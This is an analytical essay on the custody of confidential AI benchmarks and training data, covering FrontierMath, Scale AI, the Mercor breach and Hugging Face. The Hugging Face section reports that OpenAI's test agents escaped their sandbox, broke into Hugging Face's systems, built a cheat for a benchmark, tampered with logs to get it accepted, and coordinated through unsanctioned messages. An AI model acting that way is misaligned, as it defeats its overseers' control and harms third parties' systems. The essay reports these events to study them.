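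Suppose a model had memorised the answers to 35 of the 237 problems and could not have solved those 35 otherwise. This would raise its score on the 237 by 15 points and its overall score by 12, yet the comparison would miss it about half the time. Withholding more solutions would help only a little. If the 290 problems were split evenly, the gap would still have to exceed about 11 points to be detected. In Tier 4, with 28 problems against 20, it would have to be about 28 points.

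The Tier 4 results raise a different difficulty, because they suggest that the withheld problems are easier than the other 28. If so, a model could gain a good deal from training on those 28 and still score lower on them than on the withheld problems. Epoch AI correctly summed up GPT-5.2 Pro's results as "no evidence of over-fitting", but the model did so much better on the withheld problems that a difference this large would arise only about 3% of the time if the two sets were equally hard. GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro also did better on the withheld problems, though the three results are not independent because the problems were the same.

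Testing a model from a company that had seen neither part would show how much of the gap comes from difficulty. Epoch has tested such systems, including one from another developer, described in *AI co-mathematician* (2026), that solved 23 of the 48 Tier 4 problems. Epoch entered the problems and collected the answers itself, and the system's developers did not see the problems or watch it work. If this system also solved a larger share of the 20 withheld problems than of the rest, the OpenAI models' better scores on the withheld problems would seem to be simply because those problems are easier.

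Testing also makes the withheld problems less secret. Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, so the statements of all 48 problems went to OpenAI's servers. For data security, Epoch ran DeepSeek-V3.2, which other companies can host, through the hosting company Fireworks instead of the developer's own service.

### Access and disclosure since 2025

Epoch AI changed its policy in June 2025. It said OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models". Epoch promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks, offer AI companies equitable access, tell all contributors who is paying, and release no benchmark without naming its funders. Tier 4 stayed on the old terms because the policy came too late to cover it.

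Epoch AI's later benchmark, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, is a collection of mathematical problems that nobody has solved. Epoch offers the programs that check candidate solutions to anyone for a fee, and commits to granting access uniformly and not exclusively to any entity.

Epoch AI still takes money from companies whose models it tests. When it evaluated Grok 4 in 2025, xAI paid for the work and supplied computing credits. Epoch disclosed the payment and said it had signed no non-disclosure agreement and publishes all results regardless of performance. This is a clear improvement on the FrontierMath contract, because readers can consider the payment when judging the score. Epoch still has a financial incentive to keep its clients happy, as does an auditor paid by the company it audits. Disclosure would help even less if one customer owned a large stake in the custodian, as happened at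 the data supplier Scale AI.

FrontierMath also had many more errors than Epoch AI knew about in 2025. That year, Epoch's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* put the known uncorrected errors at 2% of the private problems in Tiers 1–3. In May 2026, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the whole benchmark. Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of them.

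Secrecy probably helped the errors go unnoticed, since few people outside Epoch and OpenAI could read the problems. The random spot check that Rajore and colleagues proposed would have needed only a small sample to find them. With 42% of the problems faulty, the chance of drawing ten sound ones in a row is about $0.58^{10}$, or 0.4%. But the auditor would have to be skilled enough to spot the faults, and a single problem can take an expert days.

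The errors also weaken the earlier comparisons between exposed and withheld problems, all of which used the uncorrected set. But they may offer a better test for misuse than the held-out set does. Where the old answer key was wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly will usually give a different answer. Repeated matches with the key's wrong answers would be hard to explain unless the model had been exposed to the key or had made the same mistakes as the people who wrote it.

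In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed a score of 98% on Tier 4. The corrected version has 41 private problems, so the model missed one. It therefore missed at most one of the problems whose solutions Epoch withholds, and training on the solutions OpenAI was given could not explain that result. Anyone who suspected cheating would have to suspect that OpenAI had used the withheld problem statements, which its servers received each time Epoch tested one of its models.

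## Scale AI: a shared supplier part-owned by one customer

Meta announced its tie to Scale AI at once, whereas OpenAI's tie to FrontierMath came out only after the mathematicians had done their work. Within days of Meta's announcement, Scale's largest customer was reportedly preparing to leave. Scale, founded in 2016, sells training data that people have written or graded. Before June 2025 its customers included Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Meta. None of them had appointed Scale as a custodian, but it held secrets belonging to several direct competitors.

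### What a labeller learns

A laboratory first trains a model on a huge amount of text, then improves it with examples from people, a stage called post-training. During post-training, it may send a data-labelling company a set of prompts, its new model's answers to them, and rules for grading the answers. The company's workers score the answers or write better ones, and the laboratory trains the model on the results. Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025) describes a workforce that includes historians and scientists, and says a single annotation can cost up to $100.

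The labeller can tell from the prompts in such an order what the laboratory wants its model to do, and from the answers how well an unreleased model does it. The grading rules show what the laboratory considers a good answer, which may have taken months to work out. The size of each order suggests which weaknesses the laboratory most wants to fix. Anyone who saw a rival's orders for a year could make a decent guess at its next product.

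Some of this material became public in June 2025 because Scale had kept it in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) summarises an investigation by Business Insider, whose reporters read thousands of pages in 85 documents. At least seven were confidential Google manuals on faults in the chatbot Bard, such as trouble with complex questions, and how workers should address them. Other files described at least ten xAI projects, including one with 700 prompts for improving conversation. Meta's files included audio clips for training a chatbot's speech and standards for how expressive it should sound. Scale said it was investigating and had switched off public sharing.

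An enclave would not have solved this problem, because people have to read the material to grade it. The privacy group noyb counts more than 900,000 freelancers on Scale's Outlier platform, and in October 2026 it filed complaints in four European countries over how Scale monitors them. Reuters' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers* reports that Scale calls the complaints unfounded and says it uses its tools partly to protect confidential project information. On some projects, a tool records workers' screen activity with their consent. A labeller has few other ways to keep its workers from leaking customers' secrets.

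### The deal and the departures

Meta announced on 12 June 2025 that it was investing $14.3 billion in Scale for a 49% stake. According to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), the shares were non-voting and the price valued Scale at more than $29 billion, about twice its earlier valuation. Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder and chief executive, left to lead Meta's work on "superintelligence" but kept a seat on Scale's board. A small number of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees were expected to follow him to Meta. Jason Droege, the chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive.

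Meta was already a customer and shareholder of Scale before the deal. Fortune (2025) lists it among Scale's earlier backers, along with Amazon, Nvidia and Nat Friedman, the investor who paid for the FrontierMath pilot. Google and OpenAI had still bought from Scale, so they evidently accepted a rival as one of its many investors. After the deal, Meta owned nearly half of Scale and employed its founder.

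Within two days Reuters reported, from five unnamed sources, that Google planned to cut ties with Scale. Google had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, roughly a sixth of Scale's revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Google had talked to several of Scale's competitors that week. Microsoft was also pulling back from Scale, and xAI was looking to leave. The sources said Meta's rivals feared exposing their research priorities and plans to Meta.

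OpenAI's public position changed within a week. On 13 June its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a conference in Paris that the company would keep working with Scale as one of many suppliers. She warned that companies would slow innovation if they "ice each other out" over acquisitions (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI*). But on 19 June Bloomberg reported that an OpenAI spokesperson had confirmed the company was ending the work (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*).

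### Scale's assurance

Scale replied on 18 June in *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (Lennon and Levinson, 2025), co-written by its general counsel, Lauren Lennon. The company promised not to give Meta access to its internal systems or to customers' confidential information, to keep each customer's data isolated, and to hold Meta to the same restrictions as any other customer. It also said that Wang would take no part in daily management or customer operations and that its conflict-of-interest rules included recusal, and it cited its security certifications. Two weeks later Droege told Bloomberg that Meta had no "preferential access" to anything (*Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal*, 2025).

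Meta similarly stated in its accounts for the second quarter of 2025 that it does not have significant influence over Scale's operations. This may well be true, but it concerns Meta's power to give Scale instructions. The customers were worried that their information might reach Meta through Scale, which could happen even if Meta had no votes.

They also had no way to check the promise. Security certifications cover a company's procedures for protecting data, but auditors don't monitor a director's conversations with his other employer. A leak of this sort would leave very little trace. If Meta suddenly started working on the same weakness as Google's researchers, Google could not tell whether Meta had the idea itself, hired someone who knew, or heard it through Scale.

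Separating customers' files did nothing about what people already knew. Wang had led Scale until that week and would remember what the laboratories had been ordering. He still had a duty of confidentiality, as Lennon and Levinson pointed out, but he could hardly forget it all when deciding what Meta should work on next. Recusal suits a director with an occasional conflict, but the head of a competitor's AI programme would have a conflict in almost any board discussion of what the laboratories were buying, which was Scale's main business.

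Scale's incentives had changed as well. Semafor reported that part of the investment was an advance payment for data work, although it also expected Wang to stay on as chief executive, so its information was incomplete. The whole investment was about 70 times what Google had planned to spend with Scale that year. Scale still had a strong reason to protect its other customers' secrets, because a leak would drive them away and reduce the value of Meta's stake. But each time a customer leaves, Scale has less business left to lose and therefore less reason to protect those secrets, which gives the remaining customers more cause to leave.

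A customer could leave without believing that Scale was lying. Let $c$ be the cost of changing supplier, $L$ the loss if a competitor learned the customer's plans, and $p$ the extra chance of such a leak from staying. Leaving pays whenever

$$p > \frac{c}{L}.$$

If switching would cost Google $20 million and a leak would cost it $2 billion (both figures are invented), any extra risk of a leak above 1% would justify leaving. Scale would have had to convince Google that the extra risk was lower than that, which a statement on its blog could not do. The threshold also depends on the alternatives available. Scale had plenty of competitors, so the switching cost $c$ was fairly small, whereas a developer that distrusted Epoch had no substitute for FrontierMath.

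### Did the deal drive the customers away?

Each of the four customers gave Scale less work or planned to, but the evidence that Meta's investment was the reason is much stronger for some than for others.

| Customer | Reported decision | Who said so in June 2025 | Sign that it was leaving earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | To leave all its key contracts | Unnamed sources; Google declined to comment | It had been adding other suppliers for over a year |
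| OpenAI | To phase out the work | Its own spokesperson | It had been winding the work down for months |
| Microsoft | To pull back | Unnamed sources; Microsoft declined to comment | None reported |
| xAI | To look for an exit | One unnamed source; xAI did not respond | None reported |

The evidence that the deal drove customers away from Scale is strongest for Google. Google had been spreading its work among more suppliers, but it had also planned to spend a third more with Scale in 2025 than in 2024, so it was probably not already leaving. Reuters' sources said the deal led Google to try to leave altogether.

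OpenAI is a much weaker example. Its spokesperson told Metz that Scale supplied only a small fraction of its data, and that over the previous six to twelve months OpenAI had concluded that it needed more expertise than Scale could provide. Before the phase-out was official, Reuters had reported that OpenAI had decided to pull back several months earlier, so the company did not invent this explanation after the deal became controversial. Friar's statement does not flatly contradict it, since a company can keep buying from a supplier while buying less, but she did not sound like someone whose company had already decided to stop. The deal may have led OpenAI to stop using Scale rather than just use it less, but the public statements are not enough to tell.

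Scale's competitors quickly blamed its loss of neutrality. Turing's chief executive called neutrality "essential", Labelbox's chief executive expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue, and Handshake's said demand had tripled overnight. All three companies sold competing services, so their remarks are better evidence of a business opportunity than of why customers left Scale.

If Meta's ownership drove customers away, those that do not compete with Meta should have stayed. Reuters' sources expected carmakers and the US government to stay, and Scale later won defence work. But this pattern also fits OpenAI's explanation, because the laboratories that compete with Meta are also the ones that wanted more specialised data.

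None of these reports describes a leak of a customer's secrets to Meta. Anyone with the unprotected link, including Meta's staff, could have opened Google's manuals, but Ticong's summary gives no sign that anyone at Meta did. Business Insider published its findings after customers had begun to leave, so the findings cannot explain the first departures. Scale seems to have lost Google's business because Google worried about what Meta might learn in future.

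### Scale and its rivals since the deal

Scale laid off staff in July 2025. In September Droege insisted that the company had grown every month since the deal, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025). It could still have shrunk sharply at the time of the deal and recovered slowly since. He put revenue from its newer AI applications business at $200–300 million but described the data business only as "very, very large".

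The applications business has since become more important. Scale expects it to overtake the data business within 18 months, according to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026). When Scale AI (2026) announced Francis deSouza's appointment as CEO, it named the oil company BP and the Mayo Clinic as new customers. Mohamed's *The Anatomy of AI Deployment* (November 2026) introduces a paper that draws on dozens of deployments and sets out the framework Scale uses with governments. Hospitals, oil companies and ministries have little to fear from Meta's AI researchers, so Scale's lost neutrality matters less to them.

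Scale AI still claims, in *Reliable AI Systems for Critical Decisions*, to supply 90% of the leading builders of generative models, but the only frontier laboratory it names there is Meta. The claim does not show how much the others buy, or whether they trust Scale with anything sensitive.

Wang has kept his ties to both Scale and Meta. He was listed as a member of Scale's board in the June 2025 statement and as its chairman in the July 2026 announcement. In October 2026 he was still Meta's chief AI officer, according to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026).

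Much of the laboratories' spending now goes to newer suppliers. Even before the phase-out became public, OpenAI had turned increasingly to Mercor, a firm that recruits experts to produce training data. In August 2026 Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reported gross annualised revenue of $2 billion for Mercor and over $1 billion for Handshake. It also reported that a third firm, Micro1, had grown from $100 million to $500 million in eight months. Gross figures overstate the size of these businesses; Micro1's net revenue, for example, was only $150–200 million. Demand for data was also rising quickly, so it is unclear how much of their growth came from business that Scale lost.

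The laboratories that changed supplier no longer relied on a company part-owned by Meta, but they still share suppliers with their rivals. Micro1 can sell some of its data to several customers, at gross margins of 80–90%, which gives a labelling company a reason to prefer work it can resell. A laboratory could avoid these problems by employing its own labellers. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, told Reuters in 2025 that many laboratories wanted to do this to keep their data secure, though he sold software for recruiting labellers.

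It is not publicly known whether contracts now protect customers against a change of ownership. Reuters' sources said only that Google's contracts would let it leave quickly. An ordinary change-of-control clause, which lets a customer end a contract when someone buys the supplier, would cover an outright sale such as Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It could easily fail to cover the Scale deal, in which Meta bought less than half of the shares and got no voting rights. To cover a deal like that, a clause would have to apply when a customer's competitor buys a large stake in the supplier or hires one of its senior executives, and require notice to customers before the deal closes. It should also require the supplier to delete the material it holds, because Google could stop sending Scale new manuals in June 2025, but leaving would not get back the ones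 Scale already had.

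## Mercor: a breach at a supplier to several laboratories

OpenAI turned to Mercor while winding down its work with Scale, and by spring 2026 Mercor was preparing training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta at the same time, so it held the plans of direct competitors. The company, founded in 2023 and valued at $10 billion, hires doctors, lawyers and other specialists as contractors. Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026) reports a breach at the company in March 2026. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) also names Google as a client and reports that Mercor's annualised revenue grew from $100 million to $500 million within six months of 2025.

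### How the attackers got in

The attack began outside Mercor, with a security scanner called Trivy that the developers of LiteLLM used to check their code. LiteLLM is an open-source library for connecting software to AI services, and programmers download it about 97 million times a month. A hacking group known as TeamPCP compromised Trivy, apparently used it to steal a LiteLLM developer's credentials, and then published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. These searched any computer they were installed on for passwords and access keys, and sent what they found to the attackers. PyPI, the public site that distributes such libraries, blocked both versions after about 40 minutes.

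LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that the versions went live at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. The Next Web and the first lawsuit against Mercor give the date as 27 March, but that must be too late, because LiteLLM was already posting tools for finding the versions by 25 March. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) also fits the earlier date, since it says the intruder had access to some of Mercor's systems between 24 and 30 March.

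Blocking the malicious versions did not disable the keys they had already stolen. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) cites reports that the intruder entered Mercor with a stolen credential for its private network. It also says the security firm Wiz saw TeamPCP test which stolen keys still worked and start exploring victims' cloud accounts within 24 hours. A company that had installed either version therefore had to replace every key on the affected computer almost immediately. Mercor says it detected the activity quickly, but by its own dates the intruder had up to a week.

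On 31 March Mercor confirmed the breach to the news site TechCrunch. According to Hartman, Mercor was the first organisation to acknowledge publicly that the campaign had affected it. The extortion gang Lapsus$ had claimed responsibility for the theft and, according to The Next Web, was auctioning the data. Security researchers believe Lapsus$ works with TeamPCP.

### What the attackers took

Mercor has confirmed much less than Lapsus$ claimed. Its fullest account is a closing statement of 25 June that summarised its investigation (Mercor, 2026). The table compares this statement and the breach notice with the gang's claims, as Hartman lists them, and with the samples TechCrunch saw on the gang's website.

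| | Confirmed by Mercor | Claimed by Lapsus$ | Apparent content of the samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | The intruder downloaded data; no figure given | About 4 terabytes | A small selection |
| Contractors | Sensitive information about a "very limited subset" of nearly five million people | A 211 GB user database; about 3 TB of video interviews and identity documents | Two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems |
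| Customers | "Very limited" impact | No separate figure | Nothing identified as a customer's |
| Mercor itself | No effect on employees' data | 939 GB of source code | Slack messages and internal tickets |

The Next Web wrote that Mercor itself had found a loss of four terabytes. This seems to be a mistake. Two days later, TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reported that Mercor had not validated the gang's figure, and the closing statement gives no figure. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* reported that the gang had claimed only hundreds of gigabytes.

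The total volume of data is a poor guide to what the laboratories lost. By the gang's breakdown, about 70% of it was interviews and identity documents, whereas a laboratory's grading rules might fit in a file of a few megabytes. The Next Web, drawing on reporting by Wired, writes that the breach may have exposed how several laboratories choose their data, instruct labellers and train their models. One intrusion could affect several laboratories because Mercor worked for all of them, and pooling makes this kind of shared loss more likely. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that Mercor's workers do not know whose model they are training. That limits what one indiscreet worker can reveal, but it gives little protection against an intruder in Mercor's systems, because the company does know.

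Mercor explains the "very limited" impact by saying that many customers have the work done on their own platforms. This is sensible, because an intruder at the supplier cannot copy files the supplier never received. But some customers evidently did use Mercor's platform, and the contractors' lawsuits raise doubts about how well the separation worked for the rest. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the suits accuse Mercor of monitoring contractors' computers, and that the exposed data allegedly included screenshots. A screenshot of someone grading a laboratory's answers would show the prompt, the answer and perhaps the grading rules. If the allegation is true, Mercor may have held copies of work that its customers thought they had kept on their own systems.

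*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that information stolen from Mercor about Anthropic's past practices helped outsiders guess where to find Mythos, a model Anthropic had released only to selected companies. But one of the outsiders was reportedly also an Anthropic contractor, and Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating.

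### The contractors' lawsuits

Lisa Gill, a contractor from Hawaii, filed the first class action in a federal court in California on 1 April, the day after Mercor's confirmation. By 23 April there were at least seven. The contractors had given Mercor recorded interviews and proof of identity to get work, and the suits allege that the breach also exposed their facial biometric data. Some of the complaints concern Mercor's ordinary business practices. One suit accuses it of illegally sharing background checks with partners. Plaintiffs also claim that it trained its own models on interviews, and customers' models on material that other companies may own. The claim about customers' models, if true, would also worry the laboratories. Mercor disputes the claims as speculative and says it complies with the law.

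Gill claims in her complaint that more than 40,000 people were affected. It is hard to see how she could have known this a day after the confirmation, and ClaimDepot's *Mercor Data Breach* (2026), last updated on 23 April, notes that the total had not been made public. Mercor's public statement still gives no number. Its phrase "very limited subset" is consistent with Gill's figure, since 40,000 is less than 1% of nearly five million.

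### Meta left and OpenAI stayed

Within days of the confirmation, Meta indefinitely paused all its work with Mercor, according to Wired. A Meta spokesperson later confirmed the pause to the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI kept its current projects running while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data. According to The Next Web, Google was understood to be assessing the damage, and Anthropic had not commented publicly.

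Both responses are defensible. A pause mainly keeps new material away from a supplier whose systems an intruder might still be reading, and in early April nobody outside Mercor could rule that out. OpenAI may have known that little of its work was on Mercor's computers, or it may have been unwilling to accept a delay in training.

Meta eventually left altogether. It said the decision resulted from its security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Yet Mercor said in its closing statement that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us" over the previous few months. This is hard to reconcile with Meta's pause and departure unless Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier laboratory. Mercor gave no figures, but the revenue the press reported for it in August suggests that customers did not leave in large numbers.

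Mercor seems to have kept most of its laboratory customers after a real theft, while Scale lost Google over fears of one. One plausible reason is that a supplier can fix a security fault, but Meta's stake in Scale was permanent. Meta could also move its work to Scale more comfortably than its rivals could.

### Weaknesses inherited from suppliers

The attack could have reached Mercor even if Mercor did not use Trivy or know that LiteLLM's developers did. To rule it out in advance, a laboratory would have had to inspect Mercor, the libraries Mercor used, and the tools that outside developers used to build those libraries. Suppliers use a lot of software, and no customer inspects all of it this way.

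A rough calculation shows how small risks add up. Suppose a custodian's software depends on 500 outside packages, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a malicious release that reaches the custodian (both numbers are invented). If the chances are independent, the yearly probability of at least one such release is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{500} \approx 0.049,$$

or about 5%, before anyone has attacked the custodian directly. A depositor can interview the custodian's staff and inspect its building without learning anything about this risk.

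A custodian can reduce this risk with simple precautions. LiteLLM reports that customers who ran its official packaged version were not affected, because that package specifies the exact version of each component instead of automatically fetching the newest. Waiting a few days before installing any update would also have been enough, because PyPI removed the bad versions within the hour, but such a wait also delays urgent security fixes. Mercor says that since the breach it has audited all its outside software and now changes its access keys regularly.

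OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that the March attack affected more than 2,500 organisations. In response, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and stronger checks. *LiteLLM release v1.107.0 Compromised* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got into the release process again on 21 October and published another version that steals credentials. This time they also distributed it as a Docker package, the format that had been safe in March.

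### Late and partial notice

The depositors here were the laboratories and, for their personal data, the contractors. Both depended on Mercor to find out what they had lost. Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor* reports that when Mercor confirmed the breach, its spokesperson would not say whether the intruder had accessed customers' or contractors' data. In early April, contractors got an email about a "security incident". Those whose data the intruder had downloaded learned what had been taken from a notice dated 25 June, three months after the break-in, although Lapsus$ had been advertising such data since March. The notice also wrongly describes LiteLLM as a code-scanning tool; the scanner was Trivy.

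Some of the delay was reasonable, because it takes time to work out whose details are in a large collection of stolen files. But a contractor could have frozen their credit in April if they had known their identity documents were among them. A laboratory that learned early which project had leaked could have changed its plans, or at least stopped counting on a lead over its competitors.

Mercor says it was in regular contact with its customers and gave each one the findings that concerned it. This protects the customers from one another, as a custodian should. But each laboratory then hears about its own losses from the company responsible for them, while that company is defending itself in court and trying to keep the laboratory's business. Mercor brought in outside investigators, which makes its findings more credible. However, one of them was Mandiant, a subsidiary of Google, and the theft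 may have included the secrets of Google's competitors. There is no sign that Mandiant misused its position or that any customer objected.

None of the public statements, press reports or accounts of the lawsuits identifies a laboratory whose methods reached a competitor, but this is weak evidence that none did. Mercor says it has no evidence that the experts' personal data was used fraudulently, but it makes no equivalent public claim about customers' information. Anyone who bought a rival's training methods from Lapsus$ would also keep quiet about it. A laboratory that found a competitor using its methods would, like Scale's customers, struggle to tell whether they had leaked from the supplier or arrived with a new employee. Scale has accused Mercor itself of benefiting from such a hire. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reports Scale's allegation that a former executive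 took more than 100 confidential documents with him when he joined Mercor.

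## Hugging Face: a shared repository after a breach and an agreed sale

Hugging Face, the site where developers share models, faced both a loss of neutrality like Scale's and a loss of control over its data like Mercor's within two months of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. In September, the company agreed to a takeover by Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips.

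### What the platform stores

According to Nvidia, more than 18 million people use Hugging Face to share over 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and a million applications. The public models need no custodian, since anyone may copy them. But the company also stores things that its users want to keep from one another:

- private repositories, which only the owner and chosen colleagues can open, and which may contain an unreleased model or a company's training data;
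- restricted models and datasets, which people can download only after accepting the publisher's terms or getting its approval;
- access tokens, which programs present in place of a password, so that a thief can do whatever the token's owner allowed it to do;
- evaluation material, because the platform hosts benchmarks and their datasets, as Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, reports*, points out.

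UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia’s $12.9 billion deal with Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face sells infrastructure and collaboration tools to organisations with closed AI systems, including chipmakers.

A private setting keeps other users out, but it does not by itself keep out Hugging Face, whose servers have to open a dataset to search it and load a model to run it. The company may well restrict which employees can see private files, but a customer cannot check this. Encrypting stored files with keys the company holds would protect them if someone stole a disk, but would do little against an intruder who had the company's credentials.

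To prevent Hugging Face from reading a file, a customer has to encrypt it before uploading it and store the key elsewhere. Hugging Face then cannot search, preview or run the file, though it can still see the file's size, when it changes and which accounts download it. This works for a backup or a small team, but it works badly for a restricted model with thousands of approved users, because all of them need the key and any of them can pass it on.

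### The July intrusion

While OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in July 2026, its agents escaped the test environment and got into Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and running with reduced safeguards.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that its services used. The company was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data and advised users to replace their access tokens. It had found no tampering with public models or datasets, but this does little to reassure owners of private repositories, since an intruder can copy private files without altering public ones.

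A later, fuller account, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), reports that the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets, and no customer records except operational metadata about searches. The datasets' names and files suggest a connection to the challenges and solutions of two cybersecurity tests, ExploitGym and CyberGym. Schneier does not name the datasets' owners. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) notes that an edit to the public account replaced a stronger statement about answer keys with one about apparent connections, so the datasets may not have contained the answers to the test the agents were taking.

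This is a small loss for a platform that holds so much, but what the agents were targeting may explain it as much as how well Hugging Face protected everything else. The company's technical timeline, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers only the roughly 17,600 actions that investigators could recover, so the list of affected files may be incomplete.

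The dates in the table come from Hugging Face, Dubach, Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 | The agents take the first action that investigators later recovered |
| 11 | The agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
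| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 | Hugging Face tells the public, having reported the intrusion to the police; OpenAI contacts it about the attack without knowing its own agents were responsible |
| 19 | OpenAI finds that its agents had broken out and starts revoking the credentials they had taken |
| 20 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials, learns that it already has, and realises that the two incidents are the same |
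| 21 | OpenAI publicly takes responsibility |

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, mostly over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response. It told the public three days after ending the intrusion, before it had finished its own assessment, so that users could replace their tokens early. This was much quicker than Mercor, whose contractors waited three months to learn what the intruder had taken.

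OpenAI was the slower of the two companies. It took nine days from the agents' entry to connect them with Hugging Face, and by then the police already had a report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had earlier missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's technical report in August dates the first unexpected communication between agents to May.

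Hugging Face also nearly created a second custody problem during the clean-up. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs looked like hacking. It then used an open-weight model on its own computers, which kept the logs and the credentials mentioned in them inside the company. If the filters had been more permissive, Hugging Face might have sent stolen credentials to an outside AI company before it knew whose agents had taken them.

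### When the model under test is the intruder

In late July Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass ExploitGym. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a later investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research suggests that they were instead trying to understand how the scorer worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on a total of six days spent at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents had a cheat that worked on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it, partly by tampering with logs. About 1,200 agents took part in the unsanctioned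 exchange of messages, and noze puts the number that joined the attack at some 700.

That explanation is more plausible than a search for answers, because agents with a universal cheat had little use for individual solutions. But the five datasets fit either explanation, since anyone studying a scorer would want to see what it is supposed to accept. The records are also imperfect evidence of the agents' aims, because 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

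The difference affects what a test's keeper has to protect. Volkswagen was able to cheat on an emissions test that had no answers to steal because it knew the procedure. Similarly, if a keeper locks away the questions and solutions but leaves the scoring software within reach of the model under test, the model can use that software to cheat.

With ARC-AGI and FrontierMath, the worry was that a developer's staff would misuse questions they had received. Here, nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the test material. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said his company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. A confidentiality agreement would not have deterred the agents, who had nothing to lose by breaking it. It might still have helped indirectly, because a developer that has to pay for its agents' break-ins has more reason to act on the first warning.

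Hugging Face was not running the test. A custodian like TRUCE's host would be more exposed because it would run the model on its own computers, perhaps close to other depositors' weights and questions. If the model is good at hacking, none of those assets should be on a machine it can reach. The safest approach would be to run each test on isolated hardware that holds nothing else and wipe it afterwards. But OpenAI's technical report describes the company's test environment as secure, so depositors would want more than a description of the isolation before relying on it.

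### The sale to Nvidia

Nvidia confirmed on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia had been an investor since 2023, and Forlini (2026) reports that Hugging Face had earlier refused $500 million from Nvidia to preserve its independence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says Delangue approached him about the sale. Delangue says he now plans to run an "independently neutral platform within the Nvidia team" (Taha, 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*).

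Many of the platform's potential customers compete with Nvidia, depend on it, or both. AMD sells competing chips, and Google designs its own with Broadcom. Nolan also lists OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic among the companies developing alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Yet Nvidia has backed both OpenAI and Anthropic, and AI companies of every size need its hardware. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports that chip designers use Hugging Face to test and optimise models for their products. If they do this work in private repositories before a launch, the files could show Nvidia what a competitor's next chip does well.

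Nvidia also makes models and has released more than 500 on Hugging Face, where it is the largest contributor of open models and data. After the sale, Nvidia would own a platform that stores the tests its models take, and its announcement lists model evaluation among the services it hopes to improve. OpenAI's contract for FrontierMath gave it access to one test, whereas an owner of Hugging Face could potentially read any test stored there unencrypted.

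### What Nvidia promised

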